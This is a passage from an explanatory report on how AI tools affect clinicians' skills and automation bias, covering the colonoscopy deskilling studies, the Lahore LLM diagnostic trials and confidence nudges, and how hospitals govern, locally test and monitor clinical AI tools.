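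After AI arrived, adenoma detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with the software on than with it off, so data from that period alone would have made the software seem helpful. But even with it on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary published by the American College of Gastroenterology.

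The most serious objection to the study is that the centres' workload rose. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, that this increase could have lowered detection because doctors had less time or were more tired. Zhou points out that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they were hurrying.

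Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if chance had made their rates unusually high in the first period. Chance explains the differences between centres better than it explains why detection fell at all four.

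Osmani also asked whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy video when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may keep searching less actively when it is off. That would be complacency rather than a loss of skill. Patients would be harmed either way, but a doctor may be able to change a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

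### What happened when AI was removed in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

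| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but the experienced doctors did not. After AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point.

The decline in the Polish study could still be real. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI had been removed, so unaided performance may decline during AI use and recover afterwards. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost little skill because they hardly relied on the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it, and report that some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing.

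The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a lasting decline. The experienced doctors' detection rate was 28.3% at the start, and the confidence interval for their rate after the AI was removed runs from roughly 23% to 31%. A fall as large as the one in Poland would be just outside that range.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began to use AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and this could hide a harmful effect of AI.

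The evidence that experienced clinicians lose skill is suggestive but weak. One study found a decline that workload might explain, and two others found no lasting decline but can't rule one out. All three concern a single visual task, so it is unclear whether a doctor who relies on an LLM for diagnosis would become worse at diagnosing without it. Sánchez also concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

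Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting if AI helped enough and was nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a centre with a detection rate of 28.4% gained that much with AI but fell to 22.4% without it, it would need to use AI in about 43% of examinations to match its original rate, and any further use would be a net gain. If AI added nothing, the centre would have no gain to offset the loss. This is realistic, since Zhou reports that her hospital found no significant benefit in a three-month trial (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it) and stopped using the software.

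### Trainees who may never learn the skill

An experienced endoscopist who becomes too dependent on AI can try to return to the way she used to work, but a trainee who has always used it has no earlier skill to recover. The trainee may search the bowel less carefully because she expects the software to mark the polyps, or accept an LLM's diagnosis before trying to make her own. Her results may look good while the AI works well, so she and her teachers may not notice what she hasn't learned.

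The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for deskilling in experienced clinicians. The Polish study included no trainees. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors performed no worse after AI was removed than before they had used it, which is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to keep the improvement they showed with AI, but found no clear sign that they did. The doctors seem to have found more polyps with the software without getting better at finding them on their own.

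The comparison is hard to interpret because inexperienced doctors normally get better with practice. On average, 17 months separated the inexperienced group's unaided examinations before AI from those after it. These doctors might have improved more in that time if they had never used AI, but the study had no comparison group of inexperienced doctors who hadn't. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI was removed, too few to judge their individual performance.

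Each of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so none was a true beginner. Someone who uses AI from her first examination might learn less than they did, or might learn faster because the software shows her polyps she would have missed. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign beginners to train with or without AI, then test both groups with the software off.

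## What training and interface changes achieve

Hospitals can try to help clinicians catch more errors by training them or by changing what appears on the screen. A group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan has run three randomised trials relevant to both approaches. The researchers recruited physicians who had already taken a course on LLMs and gave each of them up to six written cases. Graders gave percentage scores for the physicians' reasoning about the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

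| Trial | Physicians | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2024 to May 2025 | 58 | LLM plus ordinary resources, or ordinary resources alone | 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without; adjusted gain of 27.5 points |
| Second, June to August 2025 | 44 | LLM advice with errors in three of six cases, or error-free advice | 73.3% with errors and 84.9% without; adjusted loss of 14.0 points |
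| Third, preprint of June 2026 | 72 | LLM advice with errors in three of six cases, with or without a warning display | 7.6 points higher with the display |

### What the LLM added for trained physicians

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, began with 60 physicians, and 58 finished. Physicians with the LLM, GPT-4o, scored much higher than those without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 22.8 to 32.2 points) and took no longer, averaging 604 seconds per case compared with 635. Both groups had taken the LLM training course, so the trial measured the benefit of the LLM, not of the training.

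It is tempting to credit the course anyway, because an earlier American trial without one found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial mentioned earlier in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues later reused the same cases in their comparison of AI-first and clinician-first work. One way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the LLM alone the physicians closed when they used it:

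| Physicians | Gain with the LLM | Gap between unaided physicians and the LLM alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Lahore trial | 27.5 points | 39 points | 71% |
| Goh and colleagues | 2 points | 16 points | 13% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 6.8 points | 12 points | 57% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 9.9 points | 12 points | 83% |

The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues closed more than half of the gap after a short live demonstration. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, so a better way of working with the LLM may achieve much of what the Lahore course seems to. They may also have known LLMs better than the physicians in the earlier American trial did, since three-quarters of the clinician-first group already used generative AI at least occasionally.

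A physician who copied every LLM answer would close the whole gap but would also copy the LLM's errors. According to LUMS, physicians outperformed the LLM in 31% of cases in the first trial. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the trial, said the LLM seemed to have missed red flags and contextual factors in those cases.

### Trained physicians who receive wrong advice

The second trial tested what trained physicians do when the LLM is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult the LLM's advice, and about 70% in each group did, according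 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The raw gap between the groups is 84.9 − 73.3 = 11.6 points, smaller than the adjusted difference of 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put a few stronger ones on one side. If the group that received errors had more of them, the raw gap would understate the harm, and the adjustment would correct for this. First-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with errors. The adjustment widened this gap too, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

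These averages cover all six cases, but the LLM's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, a 14-point average loss means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. And if the errors harmed only the 70% of physicians who consulted the LLM, those physicians lost about 40 points on these cases.

The trial shows that automation bias persists after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduces the bias. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 28 points on the flawed cases, or more. To find out, researchers would have to test trained and untrained physicians on the same flawed cases.

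### Adding a traffic light

In the third trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a change in how information appears that steers people without limiting their choices. They describe it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical test sets and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light. The percentage was the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences gives the rules for the colours:

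- Red means that the average confidence is below ChatGPT's overall accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three LLMs are 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's overall accuracy were 90%, for example, an average confidence of 85% would produce a red light and 95% an orange one.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, roughly half of the loss estimated from the second trial. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The 7.6 points are also an average across cases with right and wrong advice, so some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting right advice more, which wouldn't reduce automation bias.

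The light probably did more than the overall accuracy figure, though the trial didn't test them separately. A general warning doesn't help a clinician decide which output to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

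A bigger concern is whether the light would work on an LLM's own mistakes. The researchers inserted these errors into the advice, so other LLMs had a reasonable chance of detecting them. Mistakes that an LLM makes itself may be harder for similar models to detect, and one of the three models that rated ChatGPT-5.1's advice was GPT-5.1. If all three make the same mistake, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could make her more likely to accept it.

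Other confidence displays have the same weakness if they raise trust without improving judgement. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans, with and without a display of the software's uncertainty. With the display, they took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2, and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The time saved would help a busy department, but neither figure measures whether the physicians caught more or fewer bad outlines.

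### Medical training and the autism study

The Lahore physicians learned about LLMs, but medical training may also affect how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 paediatric clinicians and trainees whether they would refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real cases, two of them with an AI tool that underlined behaviour matching the diagnostic criteria and suggested a decision. None of the participants had any formal education in AI. The "training" in the results below is medical training:

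| Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The effect of wrong advice depended on whether participants had completed their training, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and they concerned two children. The trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, though their true accuracy could still be as high as 60%. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one of the two files stating that the child had autism, which contradicted the AI's advice. Only two of the six participants who read that file with the AI decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read it without.

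Overall accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Around 90% thought most people would learn to use the tool very quickly, but some found the slider that controls its strictness confusing.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The odds of following wrong AI advice were 91% lower among advanced residents than among junior ones. That study was small too, and the residents read descriptions of breast scans instead of the scans. Still, both results fit the earlier finding that clinicians who know less about a task have more trouble rejecting bad advice about it, and an AI course can't supply knowledge of the task.

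### Answering before the AI does

A hospital can require clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this added about a minute per case, but the trial couldn't show whether it protected anyone from wrong advice.

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still respond to it in very different ways. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept 487 of 569 right answers (86%) when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, they adopted it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Because they also changed 82 answers from right to wrong, the net gain was 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, but they were far more willing to change their answers, both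 from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the radiography experiment described earlier, participants read each X-ray before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent automation bias. It may reduce the bias, but this experiment and the dermatology and CORA studies couldn't test that, because none had a group that saw the same wrong advice before answering.

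AI may change a clinician's confidence even when she keeps her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who saw an AI assessment after their own reading of a mammogram. The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A resident can therefore become surer of a wrong answer without looking at the image again. The study had no group that reread the mammograms without AI, so some of the changes may have come from a second look.

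Even if recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice doesn't change clinicians' behaviour, it lets a hospital later work out how often they took good advice and resisted bad advice, as the CORA researchers did.

### Forced pauses

Some interfaces make users pause before accepting advice, for example by delaying the answer or asking why the AI might be wrong. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The participants weren't treating patients or working under the time pressure of a clinic.

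*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the designs that reduced overreliance most frustrating or cumbersome to use. Medical results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

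If an interface imposed a ten-second pause on each of the 30 daily outputs in the earlier example, the clinician would lose five minutes a day, or about 19 hours a year. A pause on only one output in ten would take about two hours a year, but the hospital would need a reliable way to choose which outputs to pause. A traffic light could identify them if it turned red for the AI's real errors as well as planted ones.

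Making the AI's output easier to check may be more effective. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An AI scribe could, for instance, link each sentence of its note to the matching moment in the recording. A doctor who doubts a dose could then listen to five seconds of the recording instead of trying to remember the consultation.

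### Practice with wrong outputs

Nguyen and colleagues recommend simulations in which clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. They also suggest a "diagnostic time-out" when an output conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. The clinician with 30 outputs a day meets only about three errors a week, and may never learn that she missed one. In a simulation, a trainer could show her ten errors in an hour and tell her the right answer each time.

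No trial seems to have tested whether this makes clinicians better at catching errors afterwards, and feedback alone may not be enough. In the pilot study described earlier, nurses and physicians learned after every case whether the LLM had been right, yet they accepted half of its wrong recommendations. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when these contradicted the AI's suggestions. The researchers hadn't told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and thought the physicians probably assumed it was validated and error-free. A simulation could correct that assumption at the start. It would also have to prepare clinicians for ordinary work, where errors are much rarer and other patients compete for their attention.

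The evidence is better that clinicians can learn from an AI that checks their work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied software that gave clinicians colour-coded warnings during real visits. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which the software's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't see them. The researchers concluded that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the software warned them.

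However, the red warnings reflected the software's own ratings, and two human raters agreed only weakly about which visits contained errors. The clinicians who most often left red warnings unresolved also lost some of their improvement towards the end of the active rollout. The result doesn't show that clinicians became better at correcting the software's mistakes, because the software was correcting theirs.

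### What hospitals do when they launch a tool

In TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, leaders at three American health systems describe how they prepare staff. At Mayo Clinic, clinicians in a pilot help decide whether everyone else needs hands-on sessions or only a short worksheet. Mayo sends a newsletter about updates to its clinical systems on the same day each month. After 90 days, its leaders check whether clinicians still use a tool, ask them about it on ward visits and look for repeated problems in requests to the IT department. They offer more training where these checks suggest a need.

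NYU Langone Health first runs a tool in the background for months, then sends live alerts to a small group of physician leaders. What they learn shapes the training, which teaches the clinicians who will use the tool how and why it works. The hospital also holds office hours for questions and "prompt-a-thons", where clinicians try new models on de-identified patient data.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center lets clinicians practise in a copy of their working environment that contains no sensitive patient data. When a tool goes live, it places experienced users beside their colleagues to answer questions. Colin Walsh, a physician at Vanderbilt, points out that people in a simulation have an hour set aside and "their pager's not going off 10 times". Automation complacency gets worse when people have other things to do, so it makes sense to combine practice with help on the ward.

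This evidence comes from interviews, and none of the three health systems gives figures on how many AI errors its clinicians catch. The measures they mention can improve as supervision gets worse. A doctor who signs every AI note without reading it would count as a repeat user at Mayo's 90-day check. At NYU Langone, clinicians dismissed fewer alerts after the first screen began to show how much each factor contributed to the recommendation, but that is an improvement only if the alerts they now follow are right.

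Nurses may need different training because they work with alarms more than diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital that used AI to warn of deteriorating patients. Nurses who knew more about the legal rules for AI were much more likely to report using the system according to procedure. Those with earlier training on AI governance also reported doing so more often, but this link weakened after the researchers adjusted for legal knowledge. The training may work by increasing that knowledge, in which case the adjustment would remove its effect. But the survey can't show that training works, because more careful nurses may both seek training and follow procedures.

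### General AI literacy and training on one tool

General AI literacy, a term that EU law also uses, covers ideas that apply to many tools. Training on one tool covers its purpose, settings and known weaknesses. The endocrinologist with the flagged thyroid nodule needs both, and some of what she needs comes from neither:

| What she needs to know | How she can learn it |
|---|---|
| Most flags can be false when cancer is rare | General AI literacy |
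| People tend to follow advice even when their own judgement is right | General AI literacy |
| Which patients and images the tool is for | Training on the tool |
| The tool often classes nodules as solid when endocrinologists don't | Training on the tool |
| An update changed the tool's threshold last week | A notice from the manufacturer or hospital |
| Whether this nodule is solid | Training in thyroid ultrasound |
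| How often the tool's flags are right in her clinic | Local testing |

A general course on AI devices saves time for a clinician who uses many tools, because she learns concepts such as thresholds only once. She can learn where a particular tool's threshold lies from training on that tool, but this training goes out of date when the manufacturer changes the software. Neither kind of training gives her more time to check an output.

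A clinician who took a 20-hour course like the one in Lahore and spent two hours learning each of 12 tools would need 44 hours of initial training. For a ward of 40 nurses, the general course alone would take 800 hours of staff time. A hospital might reasonably give everyone a shorter course and keep longer training for people who use high-risk tools or teach others. But the Lahore trials don't show how much of the benefit a shorter course would preserve, because they didn't compare courses of different lengths.

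Even the best-trained clinician can't tell how accurate a tool is at her hospital from the few patients she sees. If a tool flags two of her patients a month and half of its flags are false, she will see only about 12 false flags in a year. Her hospital can combine results from hundreds of patients, but only if someone there is assigned to collect them.

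## How hospitals choose, test and monitor AI tools

In many American hospitals, this job falls to an AI governance committee, which decides what AI the hospital may use and how staff will keep checking it. Hospitals organise the work differently, but a full process has about nine steps:

| Step | Who does it | Decision | What it spares the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Committee, IT staff, department heads | Which tools the hospital has and who owns each one | Finding out whether a score comes from AI |
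| Request and risk rating | Department that wants the tool, then the committee | Reject, approve quickly or review in full | Rating the risk of a new product herself |
| Review of evidence | Committee and purchasing staff | Whether the tool deserves a local test | Reading the vendor's studies |
| Local test | Data staff and specialists | Whether the tool is accurate enough here, and at what threshold | Guessing how often flags are right |
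| Silent running | IT staff and a clinical lead | Whether to show outputs to staff | Discovering technical faults during care |
| Limited launch | A few trained clinicians | Expand, change or stop | Working around a bad design |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Continue, retrain staff or investigate | Spotting a slow decline from a few cases |
| Incident reporting | Any clinician, then safety staff | Whether an error is part of a pattern | Investigating the cause |
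| Suspension or retirement | Someone with authority to switch the tool off | Pause, repair or remove | Deciding alone to ignore a failing tool |

### Inventory, requests and risk ratings

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing its purpose, intended users, conditions for use and the person accountable for it. The inventory works as a control only if the hospital refuses to switch on any tool that isn't in it.

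Hospitals have difficulty finding AI that arrived without a purchase, for example in a scanner update. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain, mostly radiologists, radiation oncologists and medical physicists, about how hospitals govern AI. One American radiologist said the department had gradually ended up with five AI tools and wasn't really tracking the quality of any. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which usually have more money and expertise than other hospitals, so the interviews may understate the problem.

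An inventory also goes out of date. If the person responsible for a sepsis alarm changes jobs and nobody replaces her, the vendor's update notices may go to an inbox no one reads.

When a department wants a new tool, the committee first decides how closely to examine it. At Bryan Health, a health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, a central workgroup decides whether a proposal needs a full review. Five smaller groups cover clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data, and each has its own 12-question assessment, so a full review can involve 60 questions. That makes sense for a sepsis alarm but would be excessive for software that predicts missed appointments.

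A risk rating depends on how staff say they will use a tool, so it can be wrong if they use it differently. For example, a committee may rate an LLM as low risk because a department wants it to summarise records, and then doctors start asking it for diagnoses. Joyce and colleagues say the team that deploys a broad-purpose tool should define its range of uses and test it across that range. They also want a separate team to oversee the deployment, with no shared members if possible, since the doctor who requested a tool may not be critical enough of it. A small hospital may not have enough people for two teams.

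Committees also differ in how willing they are to reject AI tools. A radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that one committee usually asked for better documentation instead of rejecting tools, partly because people might go around a committee that said no too forcefully. Participants described stricter committees elsewhere that act as gatekeepers.

### Reviewing the vendor's evidence

The most widely publicised American advice comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group of health systems, companies and patient organisations. Their *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will test or adjust it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also suggests collecting the answers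 on a model card. Because the federal requirement is ending, hospitals will have to ask for a model card in the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) contains sample contract language and about 15 pages of questions for vendors.

The review fails when the committee mistakes permission to sell a tool for proof that it works locally. A CE mark shows that a product meets European requirements, but a British clinical scientist described a radiologist who thought it meant the tool worked on their hospital's own data. The hospital had already deployed some AI tools. A radiologist at another British hospital said purchasing rules left no real way to test each product on local data, so staff could only ask vendors for written evidence and score it.

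### How many patients a local test needs

Suppose a committee wants to measure a tool's sensitivity at its own hospital and expects it to be about 90%. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the margin of error the committee will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139.

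Only patients who have the condition count towards the 139. If 1% of patients have it, the hospital has to test about 13,900 people to find 139 cases. Someone also has to establish the true diagnosis for all 13,900, including those the tool cleared, or the calculation will omit the cases the tool missed.

A small hospital that uses the tool on 2,000 patients a year will see about 20 cases a year, so the test would take seven years. If the vendor made two material updates a year, as in the earlier workload example, it would have changed the tool about 14 times by then. After one year, the tool might have caught 18 of the 20 cases, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

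False alarms are much easier to measure. By the same formula, the hospital needs 139 patients *without* the condition to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 5 points, and it sees that many in less than a month. A small hospital can therefore quickly learn how often the tool raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a sick patient, so two hospitals that both report a "local test" may have learned very different things about the tool.

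There are ways to make the test smaller, but each has a cost:

- The committee can accept a margin of 10 points, which takes 35 cases. The small hospital would still need almost two years.
- It can test the tool on old records, using 139 known cases and 139 patients without the condition. This avoids screening 13,900 people, but the small hospital would have to go back seven years to find the cases, and some of the scans may come from machines it no longer uses. Known cases are also the ones doctors recognised, so the tool may look better than it is.
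- It can look only for large failures. If the committee investigates whenever the tool misses 6 or more of 20 cases, it will wrongly suspect a tool with 90% sensitivity only about 1% of the time, and it will catch a tool whose sensitivity is really 60% about 87% of the time.

The last option is probably the most realistic for a small hospital, though patients may go undiagnosed for a year before the committee has its 20 cases.

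Hospitals can get an answer sooner by pooling their results. Ten hospitals of this size would together see about 200 cases a year and reach 139 in about eight months. But the average can hide a failure at one hospital. If the tool's sensitivity is 92% at nine hospitals and 60% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 89%, which looks fine. The group should also publish each hospital's results, even though they are imprecise, and each hospital can apply the six-miss rule to its own cases. All ten must use the same version of the tool and the same threshold, because a difference in either can change the sensitivity.

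*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals validate vendors' tools locally and adjust the threshold where necessary. This is sensible for a large hospital, but if a hospital has only 20 cases to test on, one or two unusual patients could determine the threshold.

### Silent running and a limited launch

A tool that did well on stored data can still fail on live data, for example because blood results reach it an hour late. In silent running, which some hospitals call "shadow mode", the tool processes live data while staff record its outputs without showing them to the treating clinicians. Staff can then count the alerts a ward would have received and fix broken data feeds before clinicians start using the tool.

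The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* calls for explicit go/no-go thresholds. Setting them before the silent run starts helps, because a committee may be tempted to accept any result after months of work.

A silent run can easily be too short. In three months, the small hospital would see about five cases, and a tool with a sensitivity of only 60% would have an 8% chance of catching all five. Participants in the interview study found it hard to decide how long trials should last, and several said manufacturers were reluctant to offer them at all. The committee also has to decide what to do if the silent tool flags a patient whom nobody is treating. Acting on the flag would mean the run is no longer fully silent, but ignoring it could harm the patient.

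Silent running can't show how clinicians react to the tool, so some hospitals next give it to a small group and ask for feedback. This can reveal problems that have little to do with accuracy. In one British case, an AI tool reported a brain haemorrhage that the radiologist didn't see. A physician who had seen the AI's result insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleed. A limited launch could show the hospital that it needs a rule for such disagreements, or that it should change who sees the output first.

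The first users of an AI tool are often volunteers who like new technology and have had extra training, so the tool may perform worse when other staff start using it. It can also fail if staff had no say in choosing it. A British radiologist said colleagues were biased against a stroke detection tool because nobody had consulted them, and some turned it off.

### How a hospital detects performance drift

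The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts doctors to discuss those patients' wishes for treatment and the end of life. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice, because they would also see no prompt for a patient who didn't need one.

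A hospital can look for drift in several kinds of data:

| What it tracks | How soon it can see a change | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, missing blood tests or the model of scanner | Within days | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Within days or weeks | A rise in missed cases |
| Outcomes, such as confirmed diagnoses or deaths | After weeks, months or years | Patients whose diagnosis comes late or at another hospital |

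Hospitals can easily track a tool's inputs and outputs because the computer already has them. But when a disease is rare, they can learn almost nothing about missed cases from the flag rate. In the small hospital with 2,000 patients and 20 cases, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 18 sick patients and 198 healthy ones, or 216 in total. If sensitivity fell to 60%, it would flag 12 sick patients and the same 198 healthy ones, or 210 in total. The tool would miss eight sick patients instead of two, but the number of flags would fall by only 3%.

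To see that decline, the hospital needs to know the true diagnoses of the patients the tool *didn't* flag. Checking a random sample of them is slow. Before the decline, only 2 of the 1,784 unflagged patients had the condition, so a doctor would have to review nearly 900 records, on average, to find one missed case.

A hospital can measure an AI tool's sensitivity by waiting for missed cases to be diagnosed, but late diagnoses make the tool look better than it is. Suppose that 20 patients have cancer and the tool catches 14, a sensitivity of 70%. If only one of the six missed cancers has been diagnosed by the annual review, the hospital counts 14 of 15 and reports a sensitivity of 93%. The other five patients may come back with symptoms next year, go to a different hospital or die of something else. The hospital can reduce this error by waiting longer before it calculates sensitivity, or by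 obtaining diagnoses from other hospitals and cancer registries, but it then learns later of any decline in the tool's performance.

Treatment can cause the opposite error. If a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient gets antibiotics early, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The record will then show a false alarm, although the alarm may have prevented the illness.

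Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide before launching an AI tool which measurements should trigger action and what that action will be. For breast screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* recommends tracking cancer detection and patient recalls against agreed thresholds, and retesting the tool when the vendor releases a new version.

Often no one is clearly responsible for monitoring AI tools. A British radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that monitoring becomes an afterthought because the initial approval takes so much work. A clinical scientist saw no point in planning it in detail until there was agreement on who was responsible for it. An American radiologist outside the academic centres said that the hospital trusted vendors to report how their own tools performed because it lacked resources.

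### Where clinicians can report errors

A clinician who catches an AI error can report it through the hospital's ordinary incident system. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals treat unsafe AI recommendations and near misses like other patient safety events. The hospital can then send details, without patients' names, to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports. If the tool is a medical device, the hospital can also report the event to the FDA.

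Duke Health has added an AI flag to its incident form. When someone reporting an incident ticks it, the tool's owners, a clinician who specialises in AI and a monitor from the governance team join the normal safety review. Duke keeps other complaints, such as a confusing display, in a separate record and tracks trends on a dashboard. It adjusts its counts for how often each tool is used, since ten errors in 100 uses are worse than ten in 100,000.

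Nobody seems to know what share of AI errors clinicians report. Joyce and colleagues give reasons to expect that it is low, but no figures. A clinician may not know that AI was involved, or may blame a colleague or herself. Patients often notice other kinds of harm first, but they usually can't see the AI. Reporting also takes time. The clinician in the earlier example, who received 30 outputs a day and detected 70% of the errors, would catch about 97 a year. At five minutes a report, she would spend about eight hours a year reporting errors she had already corrected.

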